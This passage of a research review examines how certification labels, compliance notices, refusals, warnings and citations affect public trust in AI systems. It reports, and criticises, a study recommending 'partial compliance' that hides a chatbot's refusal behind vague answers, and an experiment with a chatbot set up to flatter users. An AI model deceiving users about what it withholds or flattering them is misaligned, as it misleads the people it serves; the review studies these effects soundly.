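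*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect participants' trust, although trust rose when participants trusted the institution that had issued the seal. The online study was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed a plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

### Why the experiments disagree

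The identity of the certifier is the most promising explanation. A label shifts people's trust from the system to the certifier, so it should have no effect on someone who distrusts the certifier. The experiments in which labels worked gave people stronger reasons to trust the certifier than most real labels do. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified the system against criteria from the European Commission's group.

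The finding by Wischnewski and colleagues could reflect temperament, since a trusting person might trust both the certifier and the AI, with or without a seal. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) helps rule out that explanation. It reports two conjoint experiments with 203 Germans, which varied the features of a certificate, such as who issued it, by what criteria and how often. The choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature. A trusting temperament can't easily explain that, since it would raise a person's ratings of every certificate.

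People seem to prefer a government or non-governmental certifier to a company. When Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about who should award a label, 49 per cent of the answers named government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. In interviews with 12 other people before the survey, participants stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the company they audit.

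Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, turned the question into an experiment. They told 404 people in Britain that a certifier would test AI systems against international standards, and varied only who the certifier was. Participants then said how far they approved of that arrangement for eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing or setting insurance premiums. On a seven-point scale, average approval was:

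- 4.79 for a government institution
- 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation
- 4.19 for a commercial auditor
- 4.17 for the company itself, declaring that it met the standard

Only the gaps between government and the two profit-making options were larger than chance would explain. The gap between government and self-declaration had a *d* of about 0.4, which is still notable because Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain as a hard test, after identifying it as the European country with the lowest trust in government. The preference for government appeared in health and public safety but not in finance or social services. Since the researchers measured approval of the certifier, a person could give government the highest rating and still not trust the AI it certified.

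The stakes are a weaker explanation. Scharowski and colleagues concluded that labels do more for high-stakes systems, where trust rose by 9.1 points, compared with 6.6 for low-stakes ones. But people already trusted the low-stakes systems more, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the remaining distance to the top of the scale, the increases were similar, at 18 per cent for high-stakes systems and 20 per cent for low-stakes ones. In the third experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes*, the label raised trust by about the same amount for hiring and admissions programs as for recommendation programs, even though participants agreed that the hiring and admissions programs mattered more to them.

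What people want certified may depend on how risky the use is. Kahdan and colleagues found that for high-risk uses, people had more confidence in a certificate for the application itself than in one for the development process or the company's management. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the company's overall management of AI worked best. A company that displays a management certificate next to a medical chatbot may therefore gain less trust than it hopes.

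A label can raise trust even when people can't compare products with and without one. In the first two experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes*, each participant saw only one version of MyJob, and the label still raised trust. Side-by-side comparison probably does enlarge differences, though. Before their main experiment, Blösser and Weihrauch ran a pilot in which 302 people judged every kind of certifier, and the preferences were clearer than when each person judged only one. The pilot also named real firms as examples, so the format may not be the only reason.

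People's trust may also depend on whether they understand the label. De Almeida and colleagues explained theirs in a paragraph directly before asking about trust, but a badge in the corner of an app comes with no such explanation. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted verification of AI systems more than anything else a seal could offer, but understood verification seals the least. In the Swiss interviews, 11 of 12 people understood the label's "security" criterion roughly as its designers meant it, but only 2 understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some interviewees noticed that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and thought this could lead to "blind trust".

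In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the detailed label scored about half a point higher on competence than the simple one, so more detail can help. But the information itself may not have caused the difference. A list of seven requirements also looks more official, and the researchers didn't check whether participants had read or understood it.

### What a label does to the systems without one

In the third experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes*, each participant judged two systems. Some saw a labelled system and an unlabelled one, while others saw two unlabelled ones. People who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of the unlabelled one 0.3 points lower on the seven-point scale, and their willingness to use it was lower by about the same amount. Ratings of its goodwill and integrity did not fall by more than chance could explain.

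The loss is much smaller than the labelled system's gain of 0.79 points, but a market may contain many unlabelled systems. If one system in ten earns a label and gains 0.79 points, and the other nine lose 0.3 each, average trust falls by about 0.19 points. The real loss per system would probably be smaller, because people rarely judge a product right after looking at a certified rival. Still, a label could quite possibly raise trust in the product that carries it while slightly lowering trust in AI in general. That would be a good outcome if the unlabelled systems were worse.

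De Almeida and colleagues also told participants explicitly that the unlabelled systems had not received a certificate. In a shop, shoppers would see only that there was no label. They couldn't tell whether a product had failed the audit or had never been submitted for one, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, and both will be common as long as certification is voluntary.

Graded labels avoid this problem because a bad product has to display its bad grade. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested one modelled on the Nutri-Score, a European food label that runs from green to red. She showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first with no label and then with a low, middle or high grade for data security and privacy. Trust rose with the grade. People trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a middle grade, so a low grade reduced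 trust compared with no label.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated the test with 100 people, using a grade for overall trustworthiness and showing the fridges and voice assistants more as advertisements would, with product pictures and brand logos. The pattern was the same, and it also held for people's intention to use the products and the price they thought the products were worth. The grades did not change what people thought of the brands. A certificate for one product may therefore not improve a company's general reputation, although the brands in this study were imaginary and had no existing reputation.

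Pfeuffer reads the middling trust in unlabelled products as a bias, since people had no grounds for it, but it may also reflect a lack of opinion, because people without one would probably choose the middle of the scale. In the 2025 study, trust without a label averaged 9.8 out of 20 for voice assistants and 10.8 for fridges. In the Swiss survey it was 49 out of 100 for high-stakes systems, and in *Beyond Black Boxes* people without a label rated the systems' competence at about 4.3 out of 7. Low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey started higher, at 67, but these were systems such as route planners, which most people have used. If the middling scores mostly reflect a lack of opinion, these experiments show how labels create a first opinion about an unknown product. They are weaker evidence on whether a label would change the mind of someone who already has an opinion of ChatGPT.

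### Company principles

Google, IBM and Microsoft have published principles for their own use of AI. Kahdan and colleagues found that codes of conduct and self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy an AI system seemed, which would make sense if people discount a company's praise of itself.

The British experiment on certifiers complicates this, because people approved of a company's self-declaration and a commercial audit almost equally. The scenario may have made self-declaration seem more reliable than it would in practice. Every group was told that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, whereas in real life people would have only the company's promise to do so. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants also struggled to tell the two processes apart. If the public does too, a company gains little extra approval by paying an outside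 auditor, which weakens its incentive to hire one.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, looked at company conduct more broadly. They described imaginary companies by five traits: benevolence, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Each trait had a good, middling and bad version, making 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40 of them, without being told that the researchers would discard the first 13 ratings as practice.

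Transparency and benevolence mattered most. The best version of benevolence was a company that envisions how its technology will benefit society and uses customers' feedback to guide development. Prissé and colleagues defined transparency, roughly, as how far the company understands the way its technology reaches decisions and how to influence them. They chose this over a trait about explaining the system to laypeople because they thought the public cares whether some authority understands and validates the technology. Reliability and data quality mattered less, and they suggest that participants took for granted that the technology worked. This fits the 47-country survey, in which more people believed that AI systems work than believed that they are safe.

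The wording may partly explain the weak result for data quality. The company meant to be best trained its system on "a limited amount of data it has designed specifically for this task", while the one meant to be middling used a large amount of public data. A layperson could easily think the second sounds better.

The result on standards is the most relevant to company principles. People trusted companies more if they followed national or international standards than if they followed internal ones. Every company in the experiment followed some kind of standard, so the result doesn't show whether people trust a company with internal standards more than one with none. The researchers also left out certification and government regulation, on the advice of experts who thought these still lacked practical meaning for AI.

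Every experiment that describes a company's good behaviour has a more basic problem. Participants learn that the company listens to its customers and have no reason to doubt it, whereas the public would hear this from the company's press office and might doubt it. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* is therefore better evidence about how people want companies to behave than about how people respond when companies say they behave that way.

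### Telling customers that a system complies with the law

For *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman (2025) built a working customer-service chatbot and had people talk to it. Participants who worried more about AI were less willing to share their data with it. When the researchers signalled that the service complied with the EU's AI Act, worry had less effect on willingness to share, and people felt less vulnerable.

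This result concerns the effect of worry, not the average level of trust, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose the chatbot asks for ten details, and calm customers would give six and worried customers three. If worried customers give four or five after seeing the notice, and calm ones still give six, the notice has weakened the effect of worry. The notice's value to a company would depend on how many of its customers are worried. A company whose users are mostly enthusiasts might see no change.

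Yoganathan and colleagues also examined a signal of self-regulation, in which a company presents its own digital responsibility. They conclude that companies should build government rules into such efforts instead of presenting them solely as self-regulation. Their other studies, which included survey data from nine countries and an experiment with Facebook advertisements, suggest that people who are more concerned about AI more strongly prefer government regulation to self-regulation, so the customers most in need of reassurance are the least inclined to accept a company's rules as a substitute for the law.

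Sharing data exposes people to a possible loss, so it measures trust better than a rating of an imaginary fridge does. But the notice may have led people to share data without making them trust the chatbot. If people think the law will protect them, they have less to lose by sharing, like the shopkeeper whose contract covered every loss. The finding that people felt less vulnerable fits this explanation. The distinction matters for the claim that regulation builds trust, because people who rely on legal protection may stop sharing as soon as they doubt that anyone enforces the law.

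Participants were also told about the AI Act, whereas most people in the 47-country survey didn't know of any AI law where they lived. Companies' compliance notices may be one of the few ways the public hears about such laws. But these notices can be false, and customers can't quickly check them.

### Whether the effect survives use

People's first impression of an AI system lasts until they have some experience with it. *Certified But Imperfect* tested this in an experiment where 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. The system was certified for some participants and unreliable for some. This account relies on a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells advice on AI governance, so its figures deserve more caution than the others in this section.

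Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (an average of 3.53, compared with 3.19 if it was uncertified) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67, compared with 3.87). After they had used it, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's reliability had the strongest influence.

This suggests a limit on all the label experiments with imaginary products. Participants could never try the system, and a label has the most influence on people who haven't tried it yet. The results may apply fairly well to decisions that people make once and in advance, such as whether to install an app or let a clinic use AI on their scans. They probably apply poorly to a chatbot that someone uses every day, although even a daily user may never find out whether its medical answers were right.

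Certification also lowered trust indirectly when a system turned out to be unreliable, because people felt that a certified system had fallen further short of their expectations than an uncertified one. According to OwnYourAI, certification nevertheless helped users of the unreliable system follow its correct advice more often. A company that puts a label on a poor product can thus expect more people to try it, but also to hold its failures against it more than they would without the label.

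## What do refusals and warnings do to users' trust and behaviour?

People dislike it when a chatbot refuses a request, but a few refusals don't seem to change their overall opinion of it much. Explicit warnings can make people trust a chatbot slightly less, but experiments so far haven't shown that general warnings make people much less likely to accept what it tells them.

People usually see a certificate before they use a system. Refusals and many warnings appear during the conversation, when the user wants an answer.

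### How people rate different ways of refusing

The most detailed experiment on refusals is in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 480 American adults each put eight requests to chatbots, which produced 3,840 rated replies. For each request, participants imagined having either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask how to recover deleted messages from a phone, either to rescue a relative's family messages or to expose someone's private conversations. The wording was the same in both cases, so the request did not reveal the motive.

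GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- A flat refusal declines and adds nothing.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers information on a related, safer topic.
- Partial compliance discusses the subject in general terms, leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and doesn't mention that it has left anything out.
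- Full compliance answers the request.

For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests fully and used one of the four kinds of refusal on the malicious ones. For the others, the chatbots did the opposite. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it.

| Difference from full compliance (points) | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Seeming transparency | Frustration |
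|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a flat refusal on all four measures. Giving a reason also helped, mostly by making the chatbot seem more transparent. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

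Zheng and colleagues also estimated what best explained people's reactions. How well the reply matched the participant's expectations had an effect size of 0.73 for satisfaction, on a scale where 1 would mean that it explained everything. The participant's motive had an effect size of about zero. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, and asking whether a reply shared the information they expected is close to asking whether it satisfied them. The comparison between reply styles is better evidence because the researchers controlled which style each person saw.

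Motive also mattered, although its average effect appeared to be zero. Adding up the coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published shows that a flat refusal left people with a harmless motive about 0.7 points less satisfied than people with a malicious one, while a full answer left them about 0.3 points more satisfied. These differences roughly cancel out across all the replies, which helps explain the average. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that malicious users take refusals worse, but they base this on one part of their statistical model, read separately from the rest. In their design, refusing a harmless request was always also a mistake by the chatbot, so the parts have to be added together.

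Even participants given a malicious motive preferred full compliance. They were about 1.25 points more satisfied with a full answer than with partial compliance, and they rated the full answer as more ethically appropriate. This doesn't show that the public wants chatbots to help criminals, because the researchers worded every request neutrally and made sure that no reply contained anything harmful. In one "malicious" request, someone planning a misleading advertisement for a fad diet asked about the benefits of a balanced diet. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse that question, whoever asked it. Participants were also only role-playing. The experiment shows how people react to refusals of borderline requests, and they might react quite differently to a refusal to explain how to build a bomb.

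### Is it honest to hide a refusal?

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, especially when the user's intent is unclear. But they define it as a reply that appears cooperative while being deliberately vague, and they write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants still rated it as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, which openly told them that the chatbot was declining. Participants' ratings of transparency evidently can't reveal concealment that they don't notice.

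Leaving something out isn't dishonest in itself. Zheng and colleagues compare partial compliance to the polite vagueness people use to avoid an awkward refusal. People don't usually consider this vagueness lying, and the listener can usually tell that it means no. A chatbot's user, however, may think the vague reply is the best answer the chatbot has, and a developer who designs replies to give that impression is deceiving the user.

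The deception can also do practical harm. Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and it replies only that doses depend on age and weight. The parent may conclude that no precise answer exists and guess. After an open refusal, the parent would at least know to ask someone else. Hidden refusals also make it harder for users to work out a chatbot's limits, so they can't object to those limits or learn to rely on the chatbot only within them.

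A reasonable argument for concealment is that a malicious user learns from an open refusal exactly which detail to try to get by other means. That might justify concealment for a few dangerous subjects, but not vague answers to everyone who asks how to recover deleted messages.

A chatbot could instead give the same general information and say that it is leaving out the specifics. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. The closest response they tested was redirection, which people liked about as little as an explained refusal, but it offered a related topic rather than a general answer to the question. We therefore don't know how much of partial compliance's advantage comes from the information and how much from hiding the refusal. If it comes mostly from the information, developers could make chatbots open about refusing without making users like the responses much less.

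### What refusals do to trust

Zheng and colleagues didn't ask about trust directly, but *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer. The researchers showed 599 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions, each with a reply from an AI system. One group saw no refusals. The others saw two or four, with or without a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information. The researchers made half of the remaining answers false. The refusals were for lack of knowledge rather than safety, so they didn't imply that the user had bad intentions.

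People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 1.5 points higher for false answers than for refusals, even though people rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance.

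After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole, including how trustworthy, believable and reliable it was. These overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so people can apparently find a refusal annoying without thinking less of the system. Nahar and colleagues averaged those three ratings with ten others, on qualities such as friendliness and usefulness, so the result doesn't measure trust alone. But they also cite an earlier study in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

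Refusals didn't raise trust in the system's other answers either. Nahar and colleagues had thought that people might see a system that sometimes admits ignorance as more careful, and so believe it more when it did answer. Participants rated its answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't automatically recognise caution. But half of each system's answers were false, so the refusals weren't a sign of care, and participants were right not to trust the refusing system more. To find out whether people notice real caution, researchers would need to make the refusing system more accurate than the other.

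Reactions also depended on personality. People who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. So the users most put off by refusals may be among those who most need a chatbot to decline questions it can't answer reliably.

### Why satisfaction is a poor test of a safeguard

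A company that judged its safeguards by user satisfaction would often end up removing them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, full compliance scored best even when the user had a malicious motive, and in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a wrong answer scored better than an admission of ignorance. User satisfaction surveys also leave out the other people safeguards are partly meant to protect, such as someone whose deleted messages a user wants to read.

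The problem gets worse if developers train models on users' preferences. Nahar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The person might prefer the wrong answer "State College" to being told the model isn't confident enough to answer, and a model trained on many such choices would learn to guess. But training doesn't always favour what users like. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which are programs that score a model's replies during training. The reward models often ranked partial compliance, the kind of refusal users liked best, below the other kinds, and several ranked flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious.

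Satisfaction is still useful for choosing between refusals that protect people equally well. If a flat refusal and an explained one withhold the same information, there is little reason to use the flat one. But ratings collected seconds after a refusal may miss later effects. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals when people turn to chatbots for emotional support. Respondents rated the long-term psychological effects more positively on average (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). Only 13 of the users reported having had such a refusal, so many of these ratings are guesses.

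### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings protect people from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Each conversation lasted eight turns, and the preregistered analysis covered 2,610 people.

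A quarter of the people recruited saw no warning. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest version read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A stronger one added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest also included a statement that this behaviour had harmed users' relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, though lawmakers have been considering similar notices for companion chatbots. The two explicit warnings did change some ratings, and the table gives the effects as *d*. The Decoder reports a related finding from an earlier study in *Science*, that knowing a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from its influence on their judgement.

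| Effect compared with no banner (*d*) | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (within chance) | −0.09 (within chance) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (within chance) | −0.01 (within chance) |

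Moral trust roughly corresponds to goodwill and integrity in the 1995 model, and performance trust roughly corresponds to ability. Both fell, as they should when a chatbot has been set up to flatter, but the changes were small. With a *d* of 0.17, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

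Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. If that is right, a company could point to lower trust ratings as proof that its warning works while users went on accepting the flattery. The researchers offer three possible reasons:

- Warnings may affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. In the experiment, neither explicit warning significantly reduced how understood and cared for people felt.
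- People may not think that a general warning applies to them. They readily accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.
- A warning may make people feel that they now understand how the chatbot works, and earlier research has found that this feeling can make people rely on AI advice more.

The unchanged feeling of being understood gives the first explanation some support, but the experiment tested none of the three directly.

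The gap between trust and influence is also less certain than the paper's title implies. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. The measurements are imprecise enough that the strongest warning could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.20. For willingness to repair the relationship, the data rule out an improvement of 0.15 from the strongest warning, but not quite from the milder warning about flattery. The strongest warning's estimated effect on the belief of being in the right (0.09) is almost as large as its effect on performance trust (0.11), although only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the warnings didn't have a large effect on influence, but they may have had a small one.

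Earlier studies had compared flattering and non-flattering chatbots and found an effect on users. In this study every participant talked to the flattering version, so we can't tell how much it influenced them or how much of that influence the warnings could have removed. We also can't infer much about months of use from one short conversation with one model. Regular users might learn to recognise flattery, or they might stop noticing the banner.

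### Disclaimers about mistakes

The most familiar warning, that a chatbot can make mistakes, seems to do very little. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and an imaginary chatbot. Half of them first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Over half failed a later check of what they remembered reading about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

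The German result is compatible with the flattery experiment, where explicit warnings did lower trust. The estimated effect of the German disclaimer on trustworthiness corresponds to a *d* of about 0.14, which is close to the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but an experiment with 508 people is too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The information about sunscreen was also correct, so a large drop in trust would not have been desirable.

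*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured trust and influence separately. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some saw it with ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer changed neither their trust in AI-generated information nor how far they agreed with the article's claims. A detailed passage about how AI systems pick up biases and invent facts lowered trust, but people who read it agreed with the article about as much as people who didn't.

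Another group in the same experiment read a passage praising AI, which said that companies had put safeguards in place that made AI information increasingly accurate and trustworthy. Trust did not rise significantly, and the data were about four times more likely if the passage had no effect than if it had one. Companies often assume that people will trust AI more when they hear about its safeguards. This experiment tested that assumption directly, and the result is evidence against it. The evidence is modest, because the passage also covered other advantages of AI and each group had only about a hundred people.

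In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 imaginary chatbot replies about medical problems such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people would seek a second opinion, even though people have more reason to be careful with medical advice. The share who would seek one ranged from 50 to 89 per cent for replies with a disclaimer, and from 41 to about 88 per cent for replies without one. Trust was about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, but many people still accepted some of the wrong advice.

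Those ranges don't isolate the effect of the disclaimers, because the replies also differed in accuracy. Six of the seven replies with a disclaimer gave accurate advice, compared with four of the eight without one, so people who saw a disclaimer often had less reason to want a second opinion. The 89 per cent came from a reply that had a disclaimer but also said heartburn is never dangerous and should be ignored, which gave people good reason to be suspicious anyway. Denecke and Gabarron, who describe their study as exploratory, judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician.

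### Which warnings might change behaviour?

Warnings seem more promising when they tell people specifically what to doubt. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, with 620 people, some participants were told after reading the misleading article that fact-checkers had found its evidence largely incorrect, and were given the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced agreement with the article's claims (*d* = 0.36). A general warning about AI before the article had an estimated effect of 0.25, which was not statistically significant, but the two effects didn't differ significantly. People who received both agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never read the article. A general warning may therefore help if a more specific one follows it.

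A chatbot usually can't fact-check its own mistakes, because it would have to know about them, but developers often know where their systems tend to fail. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, descriptions of where a system tended to go wrong helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. A health chatbot could warn parents specifically about children's doses instead of putting the same warning under every reply.

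The wording of an answer can also act as a warning. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to rely on them. Relying less on a model is an improvement only if people do so mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that most of these studies measure whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check. This makes it hard to know why a warning failed. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer the wrong fee for a transfer, under a notice that it can make mistakes. The customer may not have noticed the warning, in which case the bank could make it more prominent. But if the customer doubted the answer and couldn't find the right fee elsewhere, a more prominent warning wouldn't help, and the bank would do better to link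 to its list of fees.

Warnings may also work better before people start using a chatbot than while they are using it. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) found that warning people in advance made them less likely to choose unreliable news sources, but didn't neutralise the misinformation. In the flattery experiment, the explicit warnings likewise made people say they were less likely to use the chatbot again, but had no clear effect on what they believed after using it. None of these experiments followed people afterwards to see whether they actually stayed away.

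## Can users tell a safe system from one that only looks safe?

Users often can't tell a safe AI system from one that only looks safe. When people looked for a chatbot's faults, they generally trusted it more afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Links to sources can also raise trust in answers that few people check. A label can help people choose, but only if safe systems are much more likely to carry it than unsafe ones.

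General warnings seem to do little to reduce a chatbot's influence, so users have to notice many of its faults for themselves.

### People who test a chatbot themselves

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could ask it anything and flag whatever seemed wrong. Over 551 conversations, they mostly tried topics from their everyday use and often didn't find the problems they had expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, even if they had found problems. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

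Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that users judge a chatbot by how well it seems to perform, and see its answers as deliberate and reasoned even though a model generates them from probabilities. In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, Tolsdorf adds that ordinary users lack effective ways to test a model systematically, especially for subtle harms such as implicit bias. For example, someone might confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb but never notice that it stereotypes people.

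The rise in trust may be justified. People may have found no problems because the chatbot had none, and someone who expected insults and got an hour of polite, useful answers has learned something. But a short test should usually change their opinion only a little. Suppose half of all chatbots are safe, and a user's test finds a fault in 10 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Finding no fault raises the chance that the chatbot is safe from 50 to 56 per cent, while finding one lowers it to 25 per cent.

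So the higher trust of people who did find a problem is harder to justify. They may have expected worse, or counted usefulness as part of trustworthiness and found the chatbot more useful than expected. But if people's expectations had been accurate, the rises and falls in trust would have roughly cancelled out. A general rise means that participants either started out too suspicious or misread what they saw. To find out which, researchers could randomly give people a good or a bad chatbot and see whether the two groups' ratings diverged.

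Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, surveyed 123 Americans and found that frequent users trusted chatbots more and thought harmful outputs less likely. Frequent use may have taught them that chatbots are fairly safe, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more, so the survey doesn't show whether longer experience helps users judge safety. People can learn from experience, though, as they did in the experiment on identifying bacterial infestations.

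### Do people notice bad sources?

A link to a source gives users a way to check an answer, but it can also make the answer look reliable to people who never open it. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the same text in different forms, for example with or without links.

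In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The links also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. When Li and Aral replaced a working link with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could have been due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. But they replaced only one link in each altered answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

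When asked about inflation, Google's original answer listed higher government spending and tax cuts as ways to fight it, although these are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Links still raised trust in this answer, and this was one of only three questions for which they had a clear effect.

A smaller experiment seems to show that people notice bad sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got pages taken at random from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, only slightly above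 answers with no citations.

However, noticing that the citations were random probably does not explain why people trusted them less. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the web address only by moving the mouse over a number, which they did for about 10 per cent of the answers with citations. For these checked answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all answers with citations.

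Chance could plausibly explain much of the difference. One group saw relevant citations and another saw random ones. The published analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. People are more likely to check an answer they already doubt, so this doesn't mean that checking lowered their trust. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower trust in the chatbot's later answers, even though finding an irrelevant source is a good reason to be more careful.

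### Showing people which parts are uncertain

Few people will check every source, so some systems highlight the claims that most need checking. Li and Aral tested this kind of highlighting with another group of participants. Green meant Google had found web content similar to a statement, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours themselves, using orange for claims where they had found conflicting evidence.

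Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Sometimes participants saw both colours and sometimes only orange, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust. But if participants saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply that they trusted answers with both colours about as much as plain ones. The doubtful claims were the same in both versions, so a developer could probably mark doubtful claims without losing much trust by also marking the well-supported ones.

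The lower trust may have been justified, because the claims highlighted in orange were disputed. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted the right sentences. They also spent about five seconds less on each question when they saw highlighting, either because it helped them find the weak points faster or perhaps because they stopped reading once they saw orange.

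### Who checks an answer?

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on their general trust in chatbots than on the answer itself. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button next to the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

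Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether participants consulted them. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. They did better than less trusting participants when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, which is consistent with accepting its answers either way. Yazan and colleagues call this trust "prior", but they measured it after the task, so it may partly reflect how the task went.

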